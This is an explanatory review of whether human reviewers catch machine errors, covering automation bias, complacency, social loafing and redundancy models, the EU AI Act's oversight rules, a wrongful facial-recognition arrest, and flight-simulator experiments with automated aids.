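# Does a human in the loop reduce automation bias? Human review of machine decisions and social loafing in shared monitoring

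## What a human reviewer is expected to catch, and how reviewers fail

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks a machine's output and can stop or correct it. Police forces, welfare offices, immigration services and armed forces all use machines with some form of human review, and legislators increasingly require it. The reasoning is that machines make mistakes and that a person looking at the same case will notice them. Researchers began testing that expectation in aviation, well before the current wave of artificial intelligence. Psychologists have separately studied how effort changes when several people share a task, which is relevant because a reviewer always shares the checking with another person or a machine.

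In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake documents to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that an investigator in West Fargo ran the photo on one fake ID through facial recognition software, which returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old in Tennessee. West Fargo police passed the lead to Fargo police. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), a Fargo detective compared the bank's surveillance video with Lipps' social-media accounts and driver's licence photo, and she became a suspect. A judge signed a warrant. Lipps was arrested in July and spent more than five months in jail, according to *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026). Court records tie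 part of her detention in Tennessee to unrelated probation violations. By mid-December her lawyer had produced bank records that put her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The detective, the state's attorney and the judge then agreed to dismiss the charges, but prosecutors can file them again.

The face search was decision support, a system that alerts or advises while a person makes the final decision. The detective was the human in the loop, someone who had to approve the machine's output, or could change it, before it took effect. He had to catch a resemblance that did not amount to an identification. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* notes that, according to Lipps' complaint, both West Fargo and state policies forbid officers to rely on a face match alone.

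Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with the surveillance photos as well as the ID photo. The difference matters because the face on a fake ID may not belong to the person carrying it. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that, according to the lawsuit, a West Fargo investigator had reviewed the same lead and declined to pursue a warrant. No court has ruled on the complaint. If it is accurate, two reviewers saw the same machine output, and one of them chose not to act on it.

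The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* on facial recognition lists Lipps with people arrested in Detroit, Reno, New York and elsewhere. The list shows that this failure happens, but it can't give a failure rate because it omits the false leads that officers rightly dropped. A single arrest also can't establish whether the software swayed the officer, since people confuse similar faces even without software.

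### Approving and monitoring

A face match has no effect until somebody acts on it. If the Fargo detective had done nothing, Lipps would have stayed at home. Many people instead oversee machines that act continuously, and what the machine does stands unless they step in.

Drivers who use Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, are a familiar example of reviewers who must notice for themselves, and in time, that something is wrong, rather than approve each decision. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

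An inattentive approver therefore says yes too quickly, while an inattentive monitor fails to act. The monitor has to notice when to intervene as well as what is wrong, whereas the approver knows when a decision is due and which case it concerns. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a system that shows a reviewer every output but applies it automatically if the reviewer doesn't respond within a few minutes. Kahn and colleagues, like many others, use "human-in-the-loop" for both drivers and approvers. Limiting the term to people who approve or correct an output before it takes effect is more useful for interpreting the evidence, because a finding about drivers may not apply to people who sign off on cases one at a time.

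### The ways of failing

Automation bias is the use of a machine's output in place of searching for information and weighing it oneself. Kahn and colleagues define it more loosely, as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The problem with "too much" is that it presupposes a right amount. Following a system that is nearly always correct may be sensible, and a reviewer who occasionally overruled it just to show independence would do harm. The narrower definition describes how a person reaches a decision and applies whether or not the decision is good.

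A reviewer makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow wrong machine advice although other available information contradicts it. The Lipps arrest looks like a commission error, although the detective apparently never had the contradicting bank records in front of him. Her lawyers say those records were readily available. In the British Post Office scandal, the contradiction was much harder to overlook. A faulty accounting system showed shortfalls at hundreds of branches, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. According to Kahn and colleagues, people who trusted the system accepted the unlikely idea that hundreds of postmasters were thieves, despite substantial evidence that the software was at fault.

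Counting a reviewer's errors is not enough to establish automation bias. A reviewer who approves everything unread makes no mistakes as long as the machine makes none, and one who examines all the evidence carefully may still reach the wrong answer. Researchers also need to know what the reviewer looked at, or how often people get the same cases wrong without any advice.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. It typically sets in when the system is reliable and other tasks compete for attention. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, described something very like it after testing Autopilot in 2016. He had grown so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Researchers can measure complacency fairly directly by counting cross-checks, the times a person looks up the raw data needed to verify an output. Infrequent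 checking is not complacent in itself, since checking a small sample may be the right policy if a machine errs once in ten thousand cases and each error costs a few pence.

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events, and its decline over time is called the vigilance decrement. It can occur without an automated adviser, for example in a guard who watches a bank of screens for an intruder. A complacent operator may check too little from the first minute, whereas the vigilance decrement appears only when the same person detects less later in a session than at its start.

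The remaining two terms come from the study of groups. Social loafing is putting less effort into a task when it is shared than when one does it alone. Diffusion of responsibility is feeling less responsible for an outcome because the responsibility is shared with other people or a machine. Either can occur without the other. A nurse may feel that a colleague shares the blame for a wrong dose and still count the tablets just as carefully. Someone checking a decision may feel fully responsible for it but put in less effort because a second check seems to make the extra effort unnecessary.

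A West Fargo investigator, a Fargo detective, the state's attorney's office and a judge all stood between the software and Lipps' arrest. With this much redundancy, one checker can catch what another misses, but loafing and diffusion of responsibility could also occur. Zibolski's account includes a related mistake, the false belief that colleagues had run a search. That belief alone doesn't show loafing, because we would also need to know how hard the same detective works when nobody else has touched the case.

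These failures overlap in practice. If a technician misses a fault at four in the morning, on a reliable system that raised no alarm, with a colleague also on duty, then complacency, the vigilance decrement or loafing could each explain the omission error. The remedy depends on the cause. Shorter shifts should reduce the vigilance decrement, but there is no obvious reason they would help a reviewer who never opens the underlying file.

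### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The company that supplies the system (the provider) must build oversight measures into it, identify measures for the organisation using it (the deployer) to carry out, or both.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article therefore covers both approvers and monitors. It also names one psychological hazard, automation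 bias, which is people's possible tendency to trust the output automatically or too much, and requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of it.

Article 14 requires the provider to make awareness of automation bias possible, which is a modest demand. It sets no share of errors that an overseer must catch, and it does not require anyone to show that aware overseers catch more of them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that regulators therefore lack clear standards for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer has recognised automation bias. The gap between requiring oversight and knowing that it works is also central to the scholar Ben Green's critique of oversight policies.

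Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people by their faces without their taking part. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two suitably competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule relies on redundancy, but it does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's conclusion (nonblinded checking) or not (blinded checking).

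The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A European police force that ran a search like West Fargo's might not need a second verifier, depending on its national law.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates, such as medical devices. Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

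A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit before that date may keep selling unchanged copies of the same model. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

### Four things to compare a reviewer with

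Whether human review works depends on what it is compared with, and studies make four comparisons. Some compare people who have machine advice with people who don't, which shows whether the machine helps. Others give everyone advice, correct for some and wrong for others, to see how far people follow it. A third group compares having a machine as a partner in checking with having a second person. A fourth compares the machine plus a human reviewer with the machine alone, which is the only way to learn whether the reviewer adds anything.

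Suppose that 100 of 1,000 insurance claims are fraudulent. The machine flags 85 of the frauds and misses the other 15, which are also harder for people to spot.

| Who checks | Caught among the 85 frauds the machine flags | Caught among the 15 it misses | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unaided person | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Machine alone | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Person with the machine's advice | 78 | 4 | 82 |
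| Two unaided people | 79 | 11 | 90 |
| Person with correct advice on every claim | 78 | 14 | 92 |

The person with the machine's advice catches 82 frauds, 12 more than an unaided person but three fewer than the machine alone. The reviewer clears seven frauds that the machine had flagged and finds only four that it had missed. A manager could truthfully report either that the machine improves human work or that human review makes detection worse.

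Two unaided people do better than either, catching about 90 of the 100 frauds. This figure assumes that, within each group of claims, one person's misses are unrelated to the other's. Each person misses 22 of the 85 easier frauds, so both miss about 22/85 × 22/85 × 85, or roughly 6. The same calculation for the 15 harder frauds gives about 4. The figure also assumes that neither person makes less effort because the other is there. Formal models of effort and redundancy exist largely because that assumption is doubtful.

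The comparison with correct advice is the easiest to misread, because it overstates the harm done by automation bias. The machine fails to flag 15 frauds, which amounts to wrong advice, and the reviewer catches 4 of them, or 27%. With correct advice on the same claims, the reviewer would catch 14, or 93%, a gap of 66 percentage points. Only 20 of those points are harm from the wrong advice, because an unaided person catches just 7 of the 15, or 47%. The other 46 points are the help that correct advice would have given on difficult claims.

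Counting false alarms can also change whether the reviewer helps overall. Suppose the machine also flags 60 of the 900 honest claims, and the reviewer clears 40 of them. The machine alone makes 75 errors (15 missed frauds and 60 false accusations), while the machine with the reviewer makes 38 (18 missed frauds and 20 false accusations). Honest customers would much prefer to have the reviewer, but an insurer that cares only about fraud would do better without one.

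## What theory predicts when two monitors share a task

In the insurance example, one unaided person caught 70 of the 100 frauds and two caught about 90. A checker who detects a share p of the problems misses a share 1−p. A second checker who is equally good and works independently misses the same share of what the first one missed, so the two together miss (1−p)². The share of problems that at least one of n such checkers detects is 1−(1−p)ⁿ. Engineers use the same arithmetic for machine parts. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, give the example of a component that fails one time in ten. Two such components both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand.

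For p = 0.7, the formula gives 91 frauds caught, one more than in the example, because 15 of the example's frauds were harder for everybody. When one person misses a fraud, it is more likely to be a hard one, so the other may miss it too.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the 15 harder frauds are impossible for people to spot. One person still catches 70, all from the other 85. Two people catch about 82, three catch between 84 and 85, and no number of people can catch more than 85. In general, if a share c of the problems is invisible to every checker, detection can't rise above 1−c. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states the same limit for hardware, where redundancy can't reduce the chance of failure below the chance that a single cause disables every copy.

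A DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems so that the pilots could still steer if one or two failed. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls this a common-mode error. In a passage reprinted on the website Farnam Street, he warns that independence in design "is not necessarily independence in fact".

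Two people who review the same machine's output can make the same mistakes because both rely on the machine. If both look only at the cases it flags, neither sees the ones it misses, so the second person doesn't help catch them. Blinded checking stops the second person from copying the first, but both still rely on the machine. For example, two officers who separately verify the same face match, as Article 14 requires, both start from a face that the software selected for its resemblance.

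### How much slackening a pair can afford

The formula also assumes that each person works as hard in a pair as alone. If each member of a pair instead detects only a share q, the pair misses (1−q)². One person working alone misses 1−p, so the pair does better only if q is greater than 1−√(1−p).

Someone who catches 70% of problems alone can fall to 46% in a pair, and the pair will still catch slightly more than that person did alone, because the break-even point is just over 45%. For someone who catches 90% alone, the break-even point is 68%. The better the monitors are alone, the smaller the share of their detection they can lose before the gain from pairing disappears. At 50% alone, each partner can lose about two-fifths, but at 99% the break-even point is 90%, so a loss of less than a tenth is enough. Safety-critical workplaces have the most reason to pair monitors, but their monitors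 also tend to be good, so a smaller loss can cancel the gain.

A pair does worse than one person working alone only if both partners slacken. If either keeps detecting at the solo rate, the other can only add to the total, provided somebody acts on what each of them finds. Shared blind spots reduce how much both can slacken before the pair does worse. If each checker would catch 70% of frauds alone, each must still catch 45% for the pair to match one checker. With the 15 frauds that neither can detect, that rises to 49%.

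### Sagan's guards

After the September 2001 attacks, experts told the US Congress that nuclear sites needed more guards. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards could increase the risk they were supposed to reduce, and described three mechanisms by which this could happen.

Adding guards can backfire in three ways. The first is common-mode error, which in a guard force means an insider who works for the attackers. Each new guard adds to the chance of hiring one. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains the trade-off with aircraft engines. Each extra engine makes a total loss of power less likely, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. The second is social shirking, which is social loafing by guards who know that others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel well protected take on more dangerous work.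 An organisation that puts a human reviewer behind a machine might likewise give the machine cases that it would never have let the machine decide alone.

Sagan also put numbers on shirking, which Bunn (2004) reports in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same journal. Sagan assumes that a single guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards each one's effectiveness falls to zero. The table applies the redundancy formula to these assumptions and to two others. Its first column of results is an illustration that assumes a better monitor, with a detection rate of 0.90 when working alone. None of the columns contains measurements.

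| Monitors or guards | Illustration: 0.90 alone, minus 0.15 for each one added | Sagan's assumptions: 0.75 alone, minus 0.15 | Bunn's alternative: 0.75 alone, times 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.91 |

In the illustration, two monitors each have a detection probability of 0.75, which gives a combined probability of 1−0.25², or 0.94. Three monitors at 0.60 each do no better together than two, and five at only 0.30 each do worse than one. Starting from Sagan's lower figure gives the same pattern, in which a second guard helps, a third does not, and five guards leave the site less safe than one would. Cymek and colleagues summarise the argument as a gain for crews of two or three that becomes a loss in larger crews, although on these figures a crew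 of four is still marginally better than a single person.

So even under Sagan's pessimistic assumptions, a pair should do better than one person. To cancel the gain, each partner's performance would have to fall by 25 percentage points from a starting level of 75%, or by 22 points from 90%.

The collapse at six guards also depends on assuming that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by a fixed amount. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force's overall effectiveness then peaks at about 92% and declines so slowly that the force does worse than a single guard only when it reaches fourteen. With a multiplier of 0.95, overall effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards. Adding guards could even increase effort. Some guards at American nuclear plants told interviewers that they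 would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight.

Bunn mainly complained that nobody had public data on how strong any of these effects were. Sagan's argument shows that adding guards could backfire, but it can't show that a particular site has reached that point, and Sagan did not recommend against hiring more. Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage to measure how performance changes with the size of the guard force. He cautioned that shirking would probably be hard to detect in these tests because the guards know when one is under way.

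Ghaffarzadegan used a simulation instead. In that model, shirking alone made the guard force inefficient but did not make security backfire, whereas infiltration did, and shirking then made the damage worse. The first result depends heavily on how the simulated managers behave. When a site has 20% more guards than it normally needs, each guard's effectiveness drops to 0.7, so twelve guards at a site that needs ten do the work of 8.4. But effectiveness never falls below 0.55, and the managers keep hiring while they perceive a shortfall. Security recovers as the force grows, and twenty guards do the work of eleven. A control room with a fixed crew of two cannot make up for shirking by adding people.

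### Where the idea of social loafing comes from

The psychological evidence for shirking began with rope-pulling experiments that Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, published in 1913. Schimmel and Daniel, in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, describe how he measured how hard people pulled alone and in groups. If one person pulled with a force of 100, two people managed about 180 rather than 200, and the shortfall grew with group size. Ringelmann blamed poor coordination, since people in a group don't all pull at the same instant.

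In 1974 the psychologist Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the effects of coordination and effort. They blindfolded volunteers and told them that up to four others were pulling with them, when each was pulling alone. These volunteers had nobody to coordinate with, yet they pulled less hard than people who knew they were alone. Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins extended the research to clapping and shouting in 1979 and named the effect social loafing.

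Loafing should be more tempting in monitoring than in pulling a rope, because even a weak pull adds force, while a second person who finds a fault that the first has already found contributes nothing. As Cymek and colleagues point out, one motivated and diligent person can usually do all the cross-checking that an automated system needs, and people who know this may feel free to leave it to their partner.

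Karau and Williams combined 78 studies of loafing in a 1993 meta-analysis and proposed the collective effort model to explain them. According to the model, people work hard at a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help bring about something they value. A monitor will therefore make an effort only if they expect that looking harder will improve their own chance of spotting a fault, that spotting it will change what the pair achieves, and that the pair's success will bring something they care about, such as a safe plant or a good appraisal. If any one of these seems very unlikely, the model predicts almost no effort.

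The model also explains why loafing is stronger in some arrangements than in others. Identifiability matters because monitors get neither credit nor blame for their checks if nobody can tell them apart from a partner's. The partner's quality affects how much a monitor's own work changes the result. If the partner catches 90% of faults, a careful second check matters only for the other 10%. A monitor who expects the partner to do badly should loaf less and may work harder than when alone.

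The third influence is how much the two people's contributions overlap. If both watch every screen, each can rely on the other, which neither can do if they each watch half. A checking procedure that splits the work therefore removes a reason to loaf, but it also removes the second look at each case, which was the point of having two people.

### Attention and learned carelessness

Even an operator working alone may check too little. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a model that explains both complacency and automation bias by how operators divide their attention among tasks. A machine that has been reliable seems to need little attention, so the operator looks at the raw data less often and spends the time on other tasks. The shift is stronger when the workload is high and varies with the person's general trust in technology.

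An operator who doesn't open the raw data can make both omission and commission errors. Some operators open the data and still follow wrong advice because they look at the figures without fully processing them, so a count of cross-checks would miss these cases.

The model includes a feedback loop known as learned carelessness. Suppose a machine makes one error in every 1,000 outputs and the operator carefully checks the first 500. There is a 61% chance that those 500 contain no error. Having found none, the operator tries checking only half of the later outputs, then a quarter, and nothing bad seems to happen. Each cut makes the machine's errors harder to discover, since an unchecked error often leaves no immediate trace. Finding an error makes the operator more careful, at least for a time.

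### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making if it costs less than the machine's error rate multiplied by the chance of finding an error and by the harm avoided. For example, suppose a check costs £1 of a reviewer's time and finds 90% of errors, each of which would do £500 of harm. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, the check prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × £500, or £9, of harm, and the reviewer should make it every time. If the machine errs in 0.1% of cases, the check prevents an average of only 45p of harm, and the reviewer should skip it. The check breaks even when the machine errs in one case in 450.

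The harm from each error matters as much as the error rate. If each of the better machine's errors did £5,000 of harm, the same check would save £4.50, and skipping it would be complacent. Checking also reveals whether the machine has got worse, a benefit the rule leaves out, and this is a reason to check a sample even when a single check doesn't pay for itself.

A monitor's check is worth less when a partner is also checking. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a machine that errs in 2% of cases, an equally good colleague independently checks every output. The colleague will already have caught nine in ten errors, so the second check saves an average of 90p instead of £9, which is less than the £1 it costs. Even an organisation that bears the full £500 cost of a missed error would be better off without the second check. Some of what looks like loafing in a pair may therefore be a sensible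 decision not to duplicate work.

A reviewer is likely to check too little when they have less at stake than the organisation. If a lone reviewer feels only a tenth of the harm, a check that saves the organisation £9 seems worth only 90p to the reviewer, who skips it. Working in a team widens this gap, because each person's effort also benefits the others. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, therefore treats reliability as a public good, which people tend to provide too little of when contributions are voluntary.

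*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team of checkers. Each member chooses how carefully to monitor, more careful monitoring takes more effort, and everyone receives the same punishment if an error gets through. When a new member joins, the others rely on that person and reduce their own effort. Whether the team still improves depends on how the required effort rises as monitoring becomes more careful.

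Suppose that every read-through of a file takes the same effort and halves the chance of missing an error. A lone reviewer stops after four because a fifth isn't worth the effort, and misses one error in sixteen. For two reviewers, the value of another read-through depends only on how many the two have already made in total, so they also stop at four between them. If they make two each, each reviewer alone misses one error in four, and together they miss one in sixteen, the same as the lone reviewer.

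A pair does better than one person if each successive read-through is more tiring than the last, because the partners can share the read-throughs. The pair does worse if the hard part is getting to know the file and further readings are easy, because both partners have to learn it. Diffusion of responsibility makes the outcome worse. If every read-through takes the same effort and each partner feels only half the blame, for example, the pair stops after three read-throughs and misses one error in eight, twice as many as one person would have missed.

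These calculations assume that reviewers know the machine's error rate and how careful their partners are. Learned carelessness, however, is partly a theory of how people come to underestimate the error rate.

### Telling complacency from loafing

A reviewer who opens fewer files than before could be complacent, loafing or reasonably saving effort. These three explanations predict different responses when only one condition changes.

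| What changes | Learned carelessness | Social loafing | Rational checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine becomes more reliable | Less checking, as good experience builds up | No change | Less checking, as soon as the reviewer knows |
| Other tasks take more time | Less checking | No change | Less checking, because time costs more |
| The reviewer learns that a colleague checks the same outputs | No change | Less checking | Less checking, if the colleague is good |
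| A manager can see which partner made each check | No change | Checking returns towards the solo level | More checking, if the manager rewards or punishes it |
| The reviewer discovers a machine error | More checking | No change | More checking, if the error rate now seems higher |

The cleanest test for loafing uses the same logic as Ingham's blindfold experiment. The experimenter keeps the machine, its error rate and the other tasks the same, and changes only whether people believe somebody else is also checking. If people cross-check less when they believe this, the machine's reliability can't explain the drop. To isolate complacency, the experimenter has people work alone and varies the machine's reliability or the workload.

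A second test for loafing is to make each person's work visible, both in pairs and among people who work alone. The solo group is needed because most people probably check more when a manager is watching, whatever the reason they were checking too little. If loafing is part of the cause, checking should increase more among people in pairs, which would narrow the gap between them and solo workers. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) examined whether feedback on individual performance could reduce loafing between human partners.

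Loafing and rational checking are harder to separate, because both predict that a reviewer will make less effort beside a good partner. One difference is that a rational reviewer with a full stake in the outcome should keep checking whenever the expected benefit outweighs the effort, even if nobody can tell who did the work. When the partner is a machine, complacency is also hard to distinguish from loafing, because a more accurate machine is both a more reliable system and a better partner. To separate the two, an experimenter has to hold the machine's accuracy fixed and vary only whether the reviewer shares responsibility with it.

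## Simulator experiments with and without an automated aid

An aid that usually gives good warnings may make its users worse at noticing what it misses. *Automation*, a report by the psychologist Linda Skitka to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment on this question that she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in the late 1990s. It also covers a second experiment, on two-person crews.

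### One operator, with and without the aid

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target. Meanwhile, they watched a map and a set of gauges. When the aircraft passed a red or blue marker on the map, they had to press the matching button. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press another button before the gauge returned to normal by itself. The eight flights contained 100 of these events.

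Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss an event or give a faulty message, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. They had set the aid to fail 12 times. It gave no message for six events, so students could make omission errors. Six other times, it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, so students who followed the recommendation made a commission error.

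Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong messages. Only one student obeyed none of them, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. But the aided students did better over the whole session, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. The table breaks these totals down. Its first and last rows come from Skitka, and the middle two are calculated from the error counts and the totals.

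| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct message | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong message | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid responded correctly to about 11 more events than people without it when the aid was right, and to about 6 fewer when it was wrong. Some of the gain may have come from pressing the right button rather than from noticing more events, because the aid also recommended the response. On average, each correct message added about 0.13 correct responses and each failure removed about 0.52, so the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about a fifth of the events. That calculation assumes that people would have relied just as heavily on a worse aid, and it treats all events as equally important,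 although an engine fire matters more than a late radio call.

The abstract of the published article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), states that people without the aid outperformed people with it on a monitoring task. This could mislead readers, because in the NASA report's figures it is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

The NASA report also misstates the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events. Its discussion gives 65%, but the students missed an average of 2.44 events, which leaves 3.56 correct out of six, or 59%. An Aviation Today account of the published article reports that students missed 41% of these events with the aid and 3% without it, which agrees with the means. The 65% is the rate of commission errors, 3.92 out of six.

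Skitka points out that the aided students' total almost exactly matched the aid's own reliability of 88%. On average, the students responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events where the aid failed, but got 4.97 of the other 88 wrong despite a correct message. A machine acting on its own messages would have scored 88, less than one event below the aided students' total. This score is calculated because the experiment had no machine-only group.

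The unaided students sat through the same hour and missed almost none of the six events, so a long, dull session can't explain the aided students' misses. The aided students steered no better than the others, and they rated the session as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high. There is therefore no sign that they put the attention they saved into the joystick task, as would be expected under the attention model of complacency. The gauges and map were always visible and the experimenters did not track eye movements, so it is unknown what the aided students looked at.

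### Handing responsibility to the aid

After the last flight, the aided students rated statements about the aid, including one that it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges. Those who agreed more strongly with this statement had made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Diffusion of responsibility from person to machine would produce this pattern. Aviation Today describes the computer as a team member, with people loafing alongside it much as they do in human groups.

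But a correlation can't show that feeling less responsible caused the errors. The students answered after making them, and someone who had relied on the aid for an hour might well agree that it had taken over the job. A bored student might both check less and care less about who was responsible. The wording is also ambiguous, because "off-loading responsibility" for the gauges could mean leaving the aid to watch them. In that case, the answers describe the behaviour that led to the errors rather than a feeling that caused it. Errors were correlated almost as strongly with the belief that the aid improved accuracy (0.44 and 0.59). With only 39 students in the analysis, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.14 to 0.66.

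*Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their performance or accuracy reduced automation bias.

The students' opinions of the aid's reliability are just as hard to interpret. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so their reliance on it did not come from believing it nearly perfect. Skitka writes that those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. If the accompanying table is labelled correctly, however, the students who estimated more failures made fewer errors. Suspicion may have made those students check more, but they could equally have given higher estimates because they checked more and so discovered more of the failures.

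### Do professionals do better?

Undergraduates who take part for course credit after ten minutes of practice have little reason to care about an imaginary aircraft, but professional pilots have spent years learning how dangerous a missed warning can be. In related trials described by Aviation Today, pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning message. When a false fire message appeared during the flight, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

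The trial shows that expertise and a reminder don't reliably prevent commission errors. It can't show whether pilots are better off without the warning system, because a pilot without one would have no false message to follow but might be slower to notice a real fire.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how pilots responded to ice on the wings or tail, and did include pilots without an aid. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, accurate aids considerably increased the number of correct decisions. Inaccurate aids reduced performance below the unaided level, mainly because pilots followed the advice although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice reduced performance more when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. Professionals therefore showed the same pattern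 as the students: correct advice helped them and wrong advice made their decisions worse.

Manzey's group has studied more closely why people follow wrong advice. Its participants supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Each reading appears for only ten seconds after the operator clicks on it, so researchers can count cross-checks. In earlier studies with this task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not opened all the readings needed to verify the diagnosis, and people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip the checks. Manzey and colleagues later found that some participants made the same error after looking at the readings, either because they discounted contradictory ones or because they did not take in what they saw.

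Among 56 engineering students in the 2012 work, those with an aid managed faults better than those who worked manually, did better on their secondary tasks and reported a lower workload. Signs of complacency and automation bias appeared whether the aid only diagnosed a fault, also recommended repairs, or carried them out once the operator agreed.

### Steady and changing reliability

Skitka's aid failed on 12 events out of 100 because an hour-long experiment needs enough failures to analyze. A cockpit system that failed so often would never enter service. Frequent failures should keep people alert, so the experiment may understate how much operators rely on a machine that has worked for years. But participants faced no real danger, which may lead the experiment to overstate that reliance.

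Whether a machine's behaviour changes may also matter more than how often it fails. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first experiment, in which 24 adults steered and managed fuel by hand while a machine monitored four dials. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, most of which the machine detected and corrected by itself. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the operator had ten seconds to notice the dial and press a key.

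For some participants the machine detected the same share of malfunctions in every block, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. The two groups had been similarly good at spotting malfunctions when they practised without the machine, and they did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, the steady-machine group caught significantly fewer of the malfunctions the machine missed. The changing-machine group was catching more than 80% of them after the fourth block, while detection in the other group stayed low. The experimenters switched the machine off for the last 20 minutes. The steady-machine group then improved, but still detected fewer malfunctions than the other group.

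Among people with a steady machine, those whose machine detected 87.5% of malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose machine detected 56.25%. This result is hard to reconcile with learned carelessness, because a machine that misses seven of every 16 malfunctions gives people little of the good experience that would make them careless. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a view of a machine early on and stop questioning it while the machine's behaviour stays the same. However, if the groups were of equal size, only six people worked with each steady machine, so a sizeable effect of reliability could have gone undetected.

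Parasuraman and colleagues also found in 1993 that when watching the dials was the only task, people detected the machine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was steady. The poor detection therefore depended on having other tasks, which fits complacency much better than it fits the vigilance decrement.

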